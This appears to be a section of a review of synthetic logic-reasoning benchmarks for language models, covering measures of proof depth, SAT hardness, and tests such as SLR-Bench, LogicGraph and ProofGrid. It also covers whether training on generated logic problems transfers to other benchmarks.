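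Every clue in a ZebraLogic puzzle is needed for the full solution, but most individual cells can be solved without any particular intermediate step. Usually the same clues lead to the cell by several routes, or the answer is one step away. A model can therefore fill in a cell correctly without using most of the interactions between clues that make the whole puzzle difficult.

For ProverQA, a set of problems checked with a theorem prover, Juran and colleagues counted premises instead of steps. Counting premises doesn't require choosing inference rules, because a solver can test whether a smaller set still gives the conclusion. In 8 per cent of the easy problems, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 54 per cent of the hard ones, the conclusion followed from fewer premises than the problem's reasoning chain used. The chain therefore most often overstates the reasoning needed in the hard problems,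 where it is longest.

A separate program checks each of Juran and colleagues' certificates by repeating the proof, then removing one step at a time and deriving whatever still follows. The steps whose removal makes the query unreachable must be exactly those the certificate lists. For a neutral problem, the certificate contains one situation in which the premises and the hypothesis are true and one in which the premises are true but the hypothesis is false. All 540 certificates from nine logics passed. The program also rejected all 531 certificates from which the researchers had deleted a mandatory step and all 53 to which they had added a false one. It cannot check whether the English wording of a problem matches its logic.

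### Does planted depth or mandatory depth predict errors?

Juran and colleagues gave 763 FLD×2 problems to two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gpt-oss-120b, both at low reasoning effort. Every problem had a proof or a refutation. Almost every error was a "neutral" answer, meaning the model had failed to find one. Errors became more common as the stated length grew, so the planted depth did indicate difficulty.

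Longer problems also contained more general statements, which caused errors independently of length. Among problems of the same stated length, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy was 20 to 40 points lower when the proof included a general statement. FLD×2 often words such statements with "some" or "something", as in "Some man is unplanned if...", and the models tended to read "some man" as one particular man. Changing only that word to "every" or "everything" raised accuracy by 7 points for gpt-oss-120b and 5 for DeepSeek, though the uncertainty intervals reach down to about zero.

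The share of steps that were mandatory mattered only for gpt-oss-120b. Among problems of similar length, the model did better when every step of the smallest proof was mandatory and worse when the premises allowed several routes. If mandatory steps simply made a problem harder, it should have done worse on the problems where every step was mandatory.

A further test used 600 problems with 1 to 20 mandatory steps each and clearly worded general statements. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the problems that could be proved or refuted.

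| Model | 1–3 mandatory steps | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 90 | 45 | 22 | 13 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 89 | 40 | 13 | 10 |

Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy still fell from 58 per cent on those with up to seven steps to 17 per cent on those with thirteen or more, so longer texts don't account for its decline. The latter figure is below the one in three that guessing among the three labels would give, because the model kept answering "neutral". This also helps explain why it was almost always right on the neutral problems.

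Juran and colleagues conclude that the number of mandatory steps predicts errors where FLD×2's label could not, but their experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that depth affects gpt-oss-120b's accuracy once the wording is clear. In the constructed problems, the planted depth, the smallest proof and the number of mandatory steps are equal by design, so the results can't favour one measure over another. The measures do differ on FLD×2, but they are so closely correlated that the analysis could not separate their effects. DeepSeek made no errors on the constructed problems, so no measure of depth predicts its accuracy there.

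### Random problems are mostly easy

The number of steps in a proof also doesn't measure how hard the proof is to find. A five-step proof is easy to find if only one rule applies at each point, but much harder if a solver has to try dozens of rules and abandon most of them. To measure difficulty, researchers who study search count the guesses a solver makes and the dead ends it meets.

They usually do so on satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula true. Pan and colleagues gave this problem to Transformers. Entailment in propositional logic reduces to SAT, so Evans and colleagues could check their labels with a solver. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", each with three variables, and every clause must be true.

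Suppose that a generator draws m clauses at random over n variables. Each clause rules out one eighth of the assignments, so the expected number that survive is

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ.

This average falls below 1 when m/n exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19, so above that density a large random formula almost certainly has no solution. The real threshold is lower, about 4.27 clauses per variable, because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, prove that it is at most 4.26678. They credit Carenini with the recent proof that a sharp threshold exists. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026) gives a more readable account of OpenAI's resolution of the same question.

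Well below the threshold, a formula has many solutions, so a solver soon finds one. Well above it, the solver quickly finds a contradiction. Near it, the solver may have to search for a long time to determine whether a solution exists. A generator that draws the numbers of clauses and variables from wide ranges therefore produces mostly easy problems. Dilkas and Belle recall that comparisons between SAT solvers were unreliable until researchers began to study random formulas systematically, about thirty years before their work.

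Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, applied this to rules in English. RuleTaker's language can express hard problems, but when they ran a solver on the dataset, it made no guesses and hit no dead ends on the median problem. They then converted random 3-SAT formulas near the satisfiability threshold into RuleTaker-style facts and rules. T5, a Transformer trained on RuleTaker, scored 97.5 per cent on the original problems and 57.7 per cent on the new ones. RoBERTa fell from 98.7 to 59.6 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

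Hardness is only one possible cause of this fall. The new problems came from a different sampler, and BERT lost almost as much when only the sampler changed. They were also small, with five to seven variables, so a truth table for the largest has 128 rows. Easy problems from the new sampler would have shown how much of the loss came from changing the sampler.

Another of their experiments comes closer to separating these effects. They trained T5 on random problems with 5 to 12 variables, written as rules about food, such as "If carrot and not steak then apples". The table gives its accuracy (%) on easy problems, which come from the two ends of the density range, and on problems near the threshold.

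| Variables | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 98.6 | 96.0 | 92.6 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 84.9 | 69.8 | 59.1 |
| Problems near the threshold | 98.1 | 93.6 | 89.6 | 88.5 | 80.7 | 72.7 | 61.4 | 51.8 |

Problems near the threshold were usually harder, by up to 12 points, but size made more difference. T5 did worse on easy problems with 50 variables than on hard ones with 40.

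### Hard for a solver, hard for a language model?

Later tests of language models give conflicting results on whether the threshold matters. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) gave models formulas with at most ten variables and asked for a satisfying assignment if there was one. They presented some formulas as menus that had to please a group of diners. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models did well at low and high densities, but their accuracy dropped to about 10 per cent near the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 did better near the threshold than the others did on easy formulas.

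The other models also did better on formulas with many solutions, in both the easy and the hard regions. A lucky guess is more likely to work on such formulas, so part of the dip may come from formulas having fewer solutions. *SATURN* (2025), a method for training language models on SAT problems, estimates difficulty from the expected number of solutions for a similar reason.

The pattern was different with 75 variables. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 320 formulas at each of five densities. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula. Their accuracy was close to 100 per cent at a density of 3.5, where that answer is nearly always right, and close to zero at 5.0 and above, where it is nearly always wrong. Accuracy therefore followed the share of satisfiable formulas and had little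 to do with the effort a solver needs.

They then paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one that differed by a single edit, and counted a pair only if the model got both right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" scores zero, and one that guesses each answer at random averages 25 per cent. GPT-5 scored 79 per cent with 25 variables and 35 per cent with 50 variables, where only about a fifth of its runs finished. Most models without long reasoning scored below 20 per cent with 25 or more variables.

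Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, varied the difficulty for a solver while keeping the density nearly constant. Each formula is built from a graph and specifies, for every point, whether an odd or an even number of its links are "on". Together, these numbers would have to add up to an odd total, which is impossible because every link is counted at both ends. A short proof of this exists when the graph is a ladder, but when the graph is highly interconnected, every proof in the system that solvers use is very long. At about 60 variables, a standard solver met a median of 117 dead ends on ladders and 5,550 on the highly interconnected graphs.

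The three language models' accuracy did not track solver difficulty. Llama 3.3 scored 20 points higher on the ladders and Mistral Large 3 17 points higher, but Llama 4 scored 32 points lower, and the average gap was under 2 points. All these formulas are unsatisfiable, so accuracy is how often a model answers "unsatisfiable", and most scores were below 50 per cent. Scores this low make any effect of solver difficulty hard to detect. Verma also had to test the models on smaller formulas, where the gap in solver difficulty is narrower, and excluded a reasoning model that gave no answer to 78 per cent of the prompts.

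Formula size seems to affect accuracy even where no hard region exists. A fast method can solve any formula with only two variables per clause. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) built such formulas around a self-contradictory loop of implications. As the formulas grew from 5 clauses to 100, Qwen3-Next's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 77, and one of Microsoft's Phi reasoning models fell from 95 per cent to zero by 50 clauses. These formulas too are all unsatisfiable, so a model that answers "satisfiable" without solving them scores zero.

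### DeepLogic's harder sets

By this section's measures, DeepLogic's easy, medium and hard sets require the same amount of reasoning, because the distractors that Cingillioglu and Russo add never enter a minimal proof of a true query. In all three sets, a true query in the three-step task has three mandatory steps if the solver uses only modus ponens, and C(3) = 5 minimal proofs with no mandatory step if the solver may also chain implications.

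The effort of finding a proof hardly changes either. Without negation, every DeepLogic rule has a single definite conclusion, so a solver can apply the rules to the facts until nothing new appears, and never has to guess. The programs with negation contain no loops, so the solver can settle the negated predicate first and then continue in the same way. The harder sets add text to read and names to compare, but their distractors can't lead the solver to make a wrong choice.

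These measures are less informative about the false queries, which make up half of the benchmark. A false query has no proof and therefore no mandatory steps, and answering one requires a search that finds no proof. Juran and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their neutral problems. In DeepLogic, however, the lines that such a search must examine are also the same in every set.

Harder inference therefore can't explain why the networks' accuracy falls across the sets. Models can lose much of their accuracy when only the wording changes. Mystery Blocksworld is the planning benchmark Blocksworld with the words replaced, and Juran and colleagues confirmed that its plans have the same lengths and mandatory actions. Earlier language models' accuracy nevertheless fell from as much as 62.6 per cent on Blocksworld to under 5 per cent on Mystery Blocksworld.

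Only the separate experiment with chains of up to 32 steps made DeepLogic's problems deeper, and even there the depth depends on the solver. With modus ponens alone, all 32 steps are mandatory. If the solver can also combine implications with each other, there are C(32) minimal proofs (a Catalan number, about 5.6 × 10¹⁶), no step is mandatory, and the shallowest proof has six levels. The IMA network cannot merge two rules, because each iteration applies the rules to a single state that starts from the query. It therefore needs all 32 steps, whereas a Transformer could in principle learn the six-level proof.

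## What do graded logic tests show about today's language models, and does practice on them carry over?

The experimenters who trained IMA and BERT on logic problems generated the problems themselves, so they knew which test problems were in distribution. Developers train current language models on much of the public web and on other data that they don't describe, so "in distribution" has no clear boundary for these models. A tester can still change a generator's settings, but can't tell which settings, if any, are new to the model.

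The most direct danger is that a model has already seen the test problems with their answers. Generators reduce this danger unevenly. SLR-Bench, the benchmark built at the Technical University of Darmstadt to accompany *SLR*, contains rule-finding problems at twenty levels. *SLR* calls the overlap with existing data statistically negligible. This must be right at level 20, where it estimates about 10⁹¹⁹ possible problems. At levels 1 and 2, however, distinct problems are so scarce that the published training sets contain 26 and 234 problems instead of the usual 1,000, and a model could plausibly memorize much of those levels. The 1,000 test problems are also a fixed set, and the data is online, so a newer model may have trained on them.

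A model cannot have memorized newly generated problems, but it may still be familiar with their format. Once a generator is public, any laboratory can use it to produce practice problems in the same wording, and the Darmstadt group released theirs partly for that purpose. In their problems, the model must work out what distinguishes eastbound from westbound trains, a standard exercise in machine learning since 1980.

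Training on a test's own distribution can let a small model match a much larger one. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model of only 107 million parameters from scratch on stories from their own generator, about people who own, lend and break things. They then gave the same test to published models, with three worked examples in each prompt. The small model solved 57.5 per cent of the problems, and DeepSeek-R1, which is thousands of times larger, solved 56.0 per cent. On analogies between family relations, the small model scored 82 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 62 per cent. Zhu and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair contest, since their model had trained on the test's own distribution. A tester can't know whether a commercial model has had such training.

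### Finding a rule instead of following one

DeepLogic supplies the rules and asks what follows. SLR-Bench supplies the conclusions and asks for the rule, which is called induction. A very small problem of this kind might look like this:

```
eastbound(t1).   has_car(t1, c1).   car_color(c1, red).   car_len(c1, long).
westbound(t2).   has_car(t2, c2).   car_color(c2, red).   car_len(c2, short).
```

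A correct answer is `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_len(C, long).` A program then runs the model's rule as Prolog. The score is 1 if the rule and the facts about the trains together entail "eastbound" for every eastbound train and for no westbound one, and 0 otherwise. Any rule that sorts the trains correctly counts, even if it isn't the one the generator used.

Guessing hardly helps at the higher levels. An arbitrary rule with an even chance of being right about each train would pass a quarter of the time with two trains, but only about once in four billion attempts with 32. The scores therefore need no correction for chance, unlike scores on yes-or-no tests. However, the formula also gives a score of 1 on the example to `eastbound(T) :- T = t1.`, which only names the train. Testing each rule on trains that were not in the prompt would prevent this.

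The twenty levels form four tiers of five levels each.

| Tier | Trains | Cars per train | Predicates | Conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2–6 | 1–2 | 5 | 1–2 |
| Easy | 6–12 | 2–3 | 5–7 | 1–3 |
| Medium | 14–22 | 2–6 | 7–9 | 2–5 |
| Hard | 24–32 | 5–6 | 10–12 | 4–5 |

Several settings increase together, as in DeepLogic, and the way problems are generated also changes. Up to level 5, the eastbound and westbound trains differ only in features relevant to the rule. From level 6, the generator draws the trains at random, and a language model writes 30 per cent of the rules, which may use arithmetic or recursion. A drop in performance from basic to easy therefore has at least three possible causes besides size.

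Each model had one attempt at each of the 1,000 test problems. The table shows accuracy by tier and the share of answers that were valid Prolog, both as percentages.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Valid rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99 | 93 | 74 | 45 | 80 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 98 | 96 | 40 | 21 | 88 |
| o4-mini | 93 | 88 | 52 | 13 | 86 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 91 | 81 | 25 | 9 | 91 |
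| o1 | 92 | 89 | 41 | 15 | 68 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 94 | 47 | 5 | 1 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 29 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 94 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 61 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

Larger models did much better on the basic tier, where Llama's accuracy rose from 13 to 94 per cent between the 3-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions. The claim in *SLR* that larger models gain little holds for the upper tiers, where even the 70-billion-parameter version solved nothing.

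Reasoning before answering made much more difference. Average accuracy over all levels rose from 31 per cent with GPT-4o to 78 per cent with o3, which used about sixteen times as many tokens at ten times the cost. Moving o4-mini from low to default effort used five times the tokens and doubled its accuracy on the medium tier. High effort lowered that accuracy from 52 to 40 per cent but raised accuracy on the hard tier from 13 to 21 per cent. With 250 problems in a tier, chance alone would seldom produce a twelve-point fall, and the only explanation the group offers is diminishing returns.

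They also conclude that the models struggle with logic and not with writing valid rules. This fits GPT-4o, whose rules were all valid but mostly wrong. It doesn't fit o3, which gave valid answers to only 80 per cent of the problems and solved 78 per cent, so about 97 per cent of its valid rules were correct. In nearly all its failures, the answer was missing or Prolog could not read it. The group suggests that long outputs cause such failures. A model may well reach its output limit on the problems it can't solve, so a higher limit would not necessarily have turned these failures into successes. Still, o3's score of 45 per cent on the hard tier is only weak evidence that it draws wrong conclusions there.

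### Which tests are full?

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of saturation. A test is ceiling-saturated when the best two or three models score about 95 per cent or more, and discriminatively saturated when most models score above 90 per cent. In their view, a test stops being useful only when it is discriminatively saturated, because it no longer separates strong models from weak ones.

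By this standard, the basic tier of SLR-Bench is saturated. Twelve of the sixteen models in the published table scored above 90 per cent on it, and all of them date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. On the easy tier, the best models scored close to the maximum, but scores still varied among the rest. The table has no scores for 2026 models, so o3's 45 per cent on the hard tier does not show how well today's models would do.

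Newer models score at or near the maximum on several tests of deduction, including Zheng and colleagues' problems with distractors and Juran and colleagues' proofs of up to 20 mandatory steps. Both tests still distinguish between weaker models.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, tested six frontier models on a generator called ScaleLogic and found that all lost much of their accuracy at large depths. A result of 100 per cent up to 20 steps therefore applies only to the generator and range tested.

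Today's models still score well below the maximum on the test by Zhu and colleagues. In its deduction problems, the model follows events forward to find who has an object at the end. In its abduction problems, it works out a missing event from the states before and after. Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 scored 81 to 83 per cent on deduction and 26 to 27 on abduction. Both the steps and the answer have to match a stored solution, so a published model that reached the right answer in another form would fail. Format can't explain the whole gap between deduction and abduction, though, because the researchers' own model had learned the format thoroughly and still scored 56 per cent on deduction and 24 on abduction. When they trained versions with 51 million to about a billion parameters, accuracy on abduction rose only from 21 to 34 per cent.

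### Finding every proof

A correct yes-or-no answer doesn't show how a model reached it. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead ask models for every proof. In one of their examples, Emma can enter a vault after a PIN check, after a fingerprint check or with an escort, and the model should find all three routes. They count a route as a set of premises that entails the goal but has no smaller subset that does.

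Their generator starts from the conclusion and works back to premises, then returns to an intermediate statement and builds another way to reach it. Every new premise gets a fresh symbol to prevent unplanned routes. A language model turns the result into a story, and the theorem prover Prover9 checks each step. The 900 problems have between 2 and 19 routes and are split into three tiers of 300: small (two to four routes), medium (five to seven) and large (eight or more). The share of routes a model finds means little unless the list is complete, so Juran and colleagues enumerated the routes independently. They found none missing wherever the enumeration finished, which included every small and medium problem.

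To grade an answer, a language model translates each written step into formal logic and Prover9 checks it. The grades for whole proofs matched those of human experts 95 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of problems for which a model found at least one valid proof and, on average, what percentage of all routes it found.

| Model | At least one proof | All routes | Small tier | Medium tier | Large tier |
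|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 48 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91 | 46 | 59 | 45 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 88 | 40 | 54 | 39 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 62 | 16 | 25 | 13 | 8 |
| o3 | 58 | 18 | 28 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The last three columns give the share of routes found in each tier. Gemini 3 Pro scores at or near the maximum on finding a single proof, but well below it on finding all routes.

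The falling shares don't quite support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that models commit early to one route and explore less as problems grow. Small problems have at most four routes, so Gemini's 70 per cent is at most 2.8 routes per problem, while large problems have at least eight, so its 48 per cent is at least 3.9. Gemini therefore found more routes in the large tier, but the number available grew faster. The prompt asked for as many routes as possible, but we can't tell from the scores whether a model that stopped after four was unable to find a fifth or had stopped looking.

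### Writing proofs that a program can check

Arkoudas and Batzoglou remove the translation step. In the fifteen tasks of their ProofGrid, models write proofs, check them, fill gaps in them or restore hidden parts. Most tasks use a small formal language that fits in a short prompt, in which each line follows from earlier lines by a rule. A program checks the result, overlooking minor slips in notation and reporting the first real error, so a misplaced symbol doesn't count as a failure of reasoning. The statements are abstract, which leaves little for a model to recall from its training data.

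These tasks separate models that score similarly on other tests. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems scored by final answer, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 all scored between 87 and 92 per cent. On one of ProofGrid's simpler proof-writing tasks, they scored 35, 94 and 49 per cent. On a harder one, o3 scored 22 per cent and o4-mini 6 per cent, although the two do about equally well on competition mathematics. Of the 24 models tested, the strongest now do well on several basic tasks, but none solves the hardest ones, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou included to leave room for progress.

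They also tested whether models would reject, in isolation, the invalid steps they had used in their own proofs. A proof might, for example, infer "p" from "if p then q" and "q". When asked whether such a step was valid by itself, even leading models often said it wasn't. The models evidently had the knowledge to avoid the error but failed to apply it during a longer task. A yes-or-no benchmark would record neither the error nor the inconsistency.

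The conference version of the benchmark appeared in 2025, so newer models may also have trained on its format. Even then, they would have to produce a proof that passes the checker, which is much harder to do by luck than picking the right label.

### Does fine-tuning on logic problems help elsewhere?

If practice on generated logic problems makes a model reason better, the model should also improve on tests that the generator didn't produce. The Darmstadt group fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on SLR-Bench's training problems, using the hidden rules as target answers. The training data contained none of the test rules. Accuracy rose from 61 to 96 per cent on the basic tier, from 10 to 56 on easy, from 1 to 20 on medium and from 0 to 5 on hard.

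They then gave the same model multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reasoning. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, its score rose from 63.3 to 66.1 per cent. The biggest gains were on MMLU's statistics questions, from 42.6 to 59.7, and its computer-science questions, from 61 to 75. Gains on most other tests were between one and six points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the score rose from 21.7 to 28.3, but both figures are close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The comparison is only with the unmodified Llama, and fine-tuning on other material might have produced similar gains, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the logic training.

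Wang and colleagues ran the controls that this comparison lacks, with reinforcement learning. Their ScaleLogic generator varies three things independently:

- the depth D of the proofs
- the number B of candidate conclusions, of which exactly one follows from the facts
- the expressiveness of the logic, which starts with plain if-then rules and adds "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn.

The generator builds a proof for every candidate, then breaks all but one by removing one fact or rule or reversing a "not". A solver has to follow a wrong candidate's proof a long way before finding the error. Each problem gives its properties new random five-letter names. The researchers checked 1,000 problems from every configuration with a solver and found no wrong labels.

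They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, without its long-reasoning mode, by letting it attempt each problem eight times. An attempt earned 1 for the right answer in the required form and 0 otherwise, and training made the successful attempts more likely. They measured the number of training steps T that the model needed to reach 90 per cent, and found that it followed

T = a × D^γ,

where a and γ are constants for each logic. For plain if-then rules γ was 1.05, so twice the depth cost about twice the training. For the richest logic γ was 2.60, and twice the depth cost about six times as much. These curves come from a handful of depths and mostly from single runs, but the ordering held for other accuracy thresholds and for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

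The number of candidates also follows a power law, with an exponent of 1.41. Part of that growth comes from the threshold, because guessing among B candidates is right one time in B. A model that scores 90 per cent solves 80 per cent of the problems without guessing when there are two candidates, and 88 per cent when there are six.

### A gain of ten points

Wang and colleagues tested transfer on eight published benchmarks, six in mathematics and technical problem-solving and two in science. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.4 per cent before training and 60.1 per cent after 414 steps on the richest logic at depths up to 14. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 50.9 to 60.5 per cent. Practice on plain if-then rules added at most 2.6 points, even at depth 64, where the proofs were much longer. After about 100 training steps on each logic, the gain still grew from 2.3 points for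 the simplest to 6.3 for the richest, so the type of logic mattered as well as the amount of training.

The average gives small exams as much weight as large ones. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the score rose from 21.7 to 43.8. The two AIME sets and another competition with 40 questions account for more than half of the total gain. The other five benchmarks still improved by about seven points, so the effect doesn't depend on the small exams.

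The controls used the richest logic at depth 8, where the model trained for 98 steps of reinforcement learning. The table gives percentage accuracy on new ScaleLogic problems and on the eight outside benchmarks.

| Training | ScaleLogic | Eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.4 |
| Reward for the correct answer | 90.3 | 55.7 |
| Reward for the answer format only | 37.4 | 49.4 |
| Random reward | 32.2 | 48.1 |
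| Copying correct written proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 |

The model that learned to copy correct proofs was the most accurate on new problems from the generator but lost half its score on the outside benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to specialisation and forgetting. The learning rate for copying was ten times higher than for reinforcement learning, which may have made the forgetting worse. The copied proofs were also short, at about seven statements each, while most of the outside benchmarks call for long written solutions. This difference could explain why the Darmstadt group's fine-tuning did no such damage, since they tested it on multiple-choice questions.

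The successful model's answers grew from about 1,700 to 5,600 tokens during training, while random and format-only rewards made answers shorter. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to work problems out at length, which many other kinds of practice could teach. No control lengthened answers without rewarding correct logic, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from longer answers and how much from logic practice. It compares each model with its own earlier version, so at least any benchmark questions in Qwen's original training data were available to both.

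There is also a limit on depth, which practice raised but did not remove. The models trained to depths 12 and 14 did no better than guessing at about three times their training depth, even when allowed 32,000 tokens.

Finally, Wang and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from sound reasoning. The model made about 50 factual statements in each of 1,768 correct answers. Of these statements, 94.6 per cent followed from the problem, which leaves nearly three unsupported statements in an average correct answer. This is a milder form of what ProofGrid found. In 89 per cent of the answers, the conclusion followed from statements the model had already made.

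### Longer chains or more clutter?

Zhu and colleagues trained their small model from scratch because nobody can observe what a published model has already learned. They varied depth, the number of events in an object's history, from 1 to 10. They also varied environment complexity, a richer version of DeepLogic's distractors, from 1 to 6. It set how many other people, objects and crossing histories surrounded the relevant one. They first trained the model on 3.2 million small graphs of people, objects and events, with depths up to 4 and complexity up to 2. They then used reinforcement learning on 220,000 more problems, which they distributed over the sixty combinations of depth and complexity in fifteen different ways.

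Recipes that extended both depth and complexity did best. A mixture of the two solved 57.5 per cent of the test problems, against 50.3 per cent for a recipe that extended only depth and 51.0 per cent for one that extended only complexity. The mixture led by about eleven points on deduction, but on abduction it scored 23.5, about the same as the complexity recipe's 22.7.

Gains in deduction, induction and analogy were 50 to 70 per cent as large outside the practised combinations as inside them. Abduction often got worse outside them, and in six of the ten recipes tested for this, the decline was too large to be sampling error. A model that practises working backwards on a narrow range may thus lose some of that ability.

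All the gains are on problems from the same generator, so the study provides no evidence that they transfer to other tests. Each recipe also had only one training run. Changing only the type of network moved scores on one kind of problem by up to seven points, about as much as the overall gap between the recipes. Zhu and colleagues advise against treating small differences as a ranking.

Their results on curricula seem to contradict those of Wang and colleagues. With a fixed number of problems, an even mixture beat training that moved from easy to hard, and using more stages made the results worse. For ScaleLogic, moving from easy to hard lowered the exponent γ from 1.70 to 1.33 in the logic with "and". This may be because the ScaleLogic curriculum kept the shallow problems and added deeper ones only when the model reached 70 per cent, whereas each stage in the other study replaced the last,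 so the model could forget the early problems.

### What do certified problems add?

Juran and colleagues asked whether problems in which every step is mandatory make better training data. They built two training sets, matched in length and labels, from problems with planted depths of 5 to 9. The problems averaged 2.5 mandatory steps in one set and 5.8 in the other. At first, models trained on the set with more mandatory steps scored 11 points higher on one outside test. But deep proofs more often ended in a negated contradiction, so the word "not" had become a clue to the label. After the researchers balanced negation in both sets, fourteen training runs showed no clear difference in how well the models told entailment from contradiction.

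The mix of depths mattered more. A model trained only on deep problems answered "neutral" to half of the FLD×2 problems that had a proof or a refutation, although it was as accurate as other models when it gave a definite answer. Adding short proofs to the training data prevented this.

They then compared training on a mixture of nine certified problem types with training on ordinary planted proofs in the same logics. Each training set had 3,000 examples, and the models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained only to predict the label. The table shows the percentage of problems with an answer of entailment or contradiction on which each model preferred the right label, averaged over seven runs. Guessing gives 50%.

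| Test | 0.6 billion, planted proofs | 0.6 billion, certified mixture | 8 billion, planted proofs | 8 billion, certified mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 62 | 68 | 85 | 86 |
| ModalBench | 58 | 62 | 69 | 74 |
| FLD×2 | 59 | 65 | 72 | 75 |
| ProverQA | 55 | 62 | 77 | 78 |
| ProofWriter | 94 | 86 | 87 | 83 |
| TPTP | 77 | 78 | 86 | 89 |
| QMLTP | 58 | 74 | 90 | 92 |

For the largest model, the lead is one to five points on six tests, with a loss on ProofWriter. The baseline is a model trained on another synthetic dataset, not an untrained model, so these differences don't measure how much practice itself helps.

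The loss on ProofWriter reflects the test more than the training. In its test problems, 96 per cent of the contradictions have a negated hypothesis, compared with 7 per cent of the entailments. Labelling a problem a contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "not" scores 94.5 per cent, about the same as the smaller model scored with planted proofs. On the 22 problems where this rule gives the wrong answer, the certified mixture led by 17 points for the smaller model and 10 for the larger, but that is too few problems to support a firm conclusion.

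The lead came mostly from the variety of problems in the mixture, not from certification. Juran and colleagues replaced the mixture's certified derivations with ordinary ones, kept the proportions the same and found no significant change on any test. The mixture included a type of problem that the planted-proof generator can't make, in which the solver is given everything that is true in several imagined situations and must decide whether a formula holds in one of them.

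The lists in that type are complete, so anything absent from them is false, as under negation by failure. Models trained on it also applied this convention to FOLIO, where a missing fact is merely unknown, and began to answer "contradiction" to neutral problems. Their correct answers on those problems fell from 24 to 12 per cent. When the researchers hid some of the listed facts and labelled the affected questions neutral, the figure rose to 32 per cent. All of DeepLogic's tasks use the same convention, so a model trained on them would probably make the same mistake with ordinary English.

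With every mixture, the models still tended to answer that a conclusion followed after Juran and colleagues removed a premise that every proof of it needed. The RuleTaker network had made the same mistake in about a fifth of such cases six years earlier.
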